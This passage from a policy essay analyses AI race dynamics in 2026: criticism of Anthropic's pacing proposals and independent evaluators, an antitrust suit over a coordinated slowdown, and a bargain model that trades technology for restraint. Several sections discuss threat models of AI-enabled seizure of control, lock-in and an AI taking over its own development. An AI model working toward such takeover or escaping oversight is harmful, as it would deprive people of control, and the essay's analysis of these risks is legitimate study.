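Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that the leading company is writing rules for its own industry. He argues that each proposal benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic will revise any that gets in its way. He also noted in September that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares in the company.

His most detailed criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also sees a problem with pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there, while those who earn as much will depend on people with money in the company. He expects something like the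 relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

A rival does not need a perfect evaluator, but doubts about the evaluator's independence matter a great deal once a warning has frightened the rival. Suppose an independent evaluator would catch 90% of plots, but there is a 20% chance that the company has captured the evaluator, in which case it would catch none. The evaluator then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of plots. A rival that put the chance of a plot at 60% should lower it to about 30% after a clean report. That is enough to keep the peace at the original threshold of 50%, but not if a warning about lock-in has reduced the threshold to 14%.

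Amodei has since answered part of the criticism. In November he proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, and pace frontier development more generally. If the legislation passed, Anthropic could no longer ask evaluators to leave. Karpf could still reply that Anthropic wants the law to require what the company already does. A speed limit might also preserve the companies' current ranking, because those that may not go faster than the leader cannot catch up. Competitors would have less to fear if the leader also had to share access to its best systems, as Forethought and Cotra have proposed.

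There is also a good reason for the leading firm to go first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, its pause is what lowers the danger, so a company in last place could promise to pause without making anyone safer.

The law is a further obstacle. On 18 September, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The complaint raises a serious concern, since customers usually lose when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly.

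Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, and he conceded in his essay that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult. Altman said safety work need not wait for an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

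The most reassuring offer a company can make to a frightened rival is "I will slow down on the day you do", because neither then has to go first, but that offer is also the most likely to look like an illegal agreement. Unilateral steps are legally safer, though they may improve a competitor's chances. The suit could also make executives more careful about supporting restraint in public, so each would know less about what the others want. A law that set the same limits for everyone would solve the problem without any private agreement. It would also avoid a broad exemption that let the largest AI companies and the government make arrangements nobody else saw.

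The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised a simpler objection in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). It modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. This is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and nothing in the announcement slows its competitors.

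Amodei presents the steps partly as a demonstration that Anthropic believes in its own proposals, and a demonstration can matter more than the time it gains. Its strength depends on how much Anthropic gives up, which the forecast does not measure. The leading companies are only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay could halve its lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. But if Anthropic expected to recover the lost time easily, it gave up very little. Competitors who know how long a training run takes can judge which is true better than the public can.

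### Trading technology for restraint

The autumn's measures asked companies and governments to hold back without offering them much in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares discoveries of other kinds in exchange. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Alliances also helped keep that number low, and some critics think that civilian assistance spread weapons technology.

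In the model, two players do research over many periods, and neither knows when a breakthrough will come. Each advance brings some benefit but may also harm both players. Whoever first builds transformative AI gains a large reward, and the other is left worse off. Players can watch each other's progress, share some of their results, and stop cooperating if the other cheats. No authority enforces the bargain, so it has to remain in each player's interest.

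Money cannot achieve this. Suppose, for illustration, that being first is worth 100 more than being second, and that the laggard has a 30% chance of winning if it races now but only a 10% chance if it pauses for a year. It would want about 30 to pause. If the leader pays in advance, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader waits until the end of the year, the laggard's threat to race is worth only 10, so the leader has no reason to pay more. The laggard foresees this and refuses. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the bargain.

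Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between rivals is neither too large nor too small. A leader can ignore a rival that is far behind, and a rival that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. But when the near-term benefits of AI are low, a leader can sometimes persuade a distant rival to stay out of the race. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring by either side, partly because a leader that hides a discovery often cannot sell products based on it.

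American policy towards China is nearly the opposite. Chip controls are meant to widen the gap, and in the model a wide gap removes the leader's reason to bargain. Sharing could still begin with knowledge that helps both sides avoid accidents, such as the alignment research that Rendall and colleagues want states to exchange. The hotline is a small version of this, but China gives up no technology in return. The gap may also be too small for the model's bargain, since Abiri found that American and Chinese systems perform almost equally well.

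A more serious problem with this bargain is the risk of lock-in. The laggard stops pursuing the decisive technology, but the leader does not have to. The laggard can enforce the terms only by threatening to resume the race, and that threat is useless once the leader has won. A pact that makes development safer could therefore give the leader a decisive strategic advantage with the laggard's consent. A laggard that feared permanent domination would also want limits on how the leader uses the technology, or a guaranteed share of power and benefits that did not depend on the leader's goodwill.

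### What could reveal a change in first-mover incentives

The public knows of no attempt to seize control with AI during the 11 weeks between Amodei's first and second essays. This is almost no evidence about whether the measures helped, because even if the chance of an attempt were 10% a year, there would be a 98% chance of seeing none in 11 weeks.

The public record shows that competing executives will endorse restraint in principle and accept the same loose rules on the same day. It also shows that two rival governments could agree on a channel for incidents less than two weeks after one had denounced a prominent American's essay as fearmongering. But executives had reasons to attend a White House signing that were unrelated to fear of one another, and presidents and generals did not disclose how likely they thought a rival's attempt was. Their estimates of p, q and L may have risen, fallen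 or stayed the same.

Choices that required greater sacrifice would be more revealing. A competitor could adopt the 14-day wait, or Anthropic could keep it after another company had overtaken it. Beijing could let foreign inspectors into a data centre in exchange for chips. Historians needed American archives to learn which of Gorbachev's concessions had impressed officials and which they had dismissed, and similar documents from 2026 will probably stay closed for decades.
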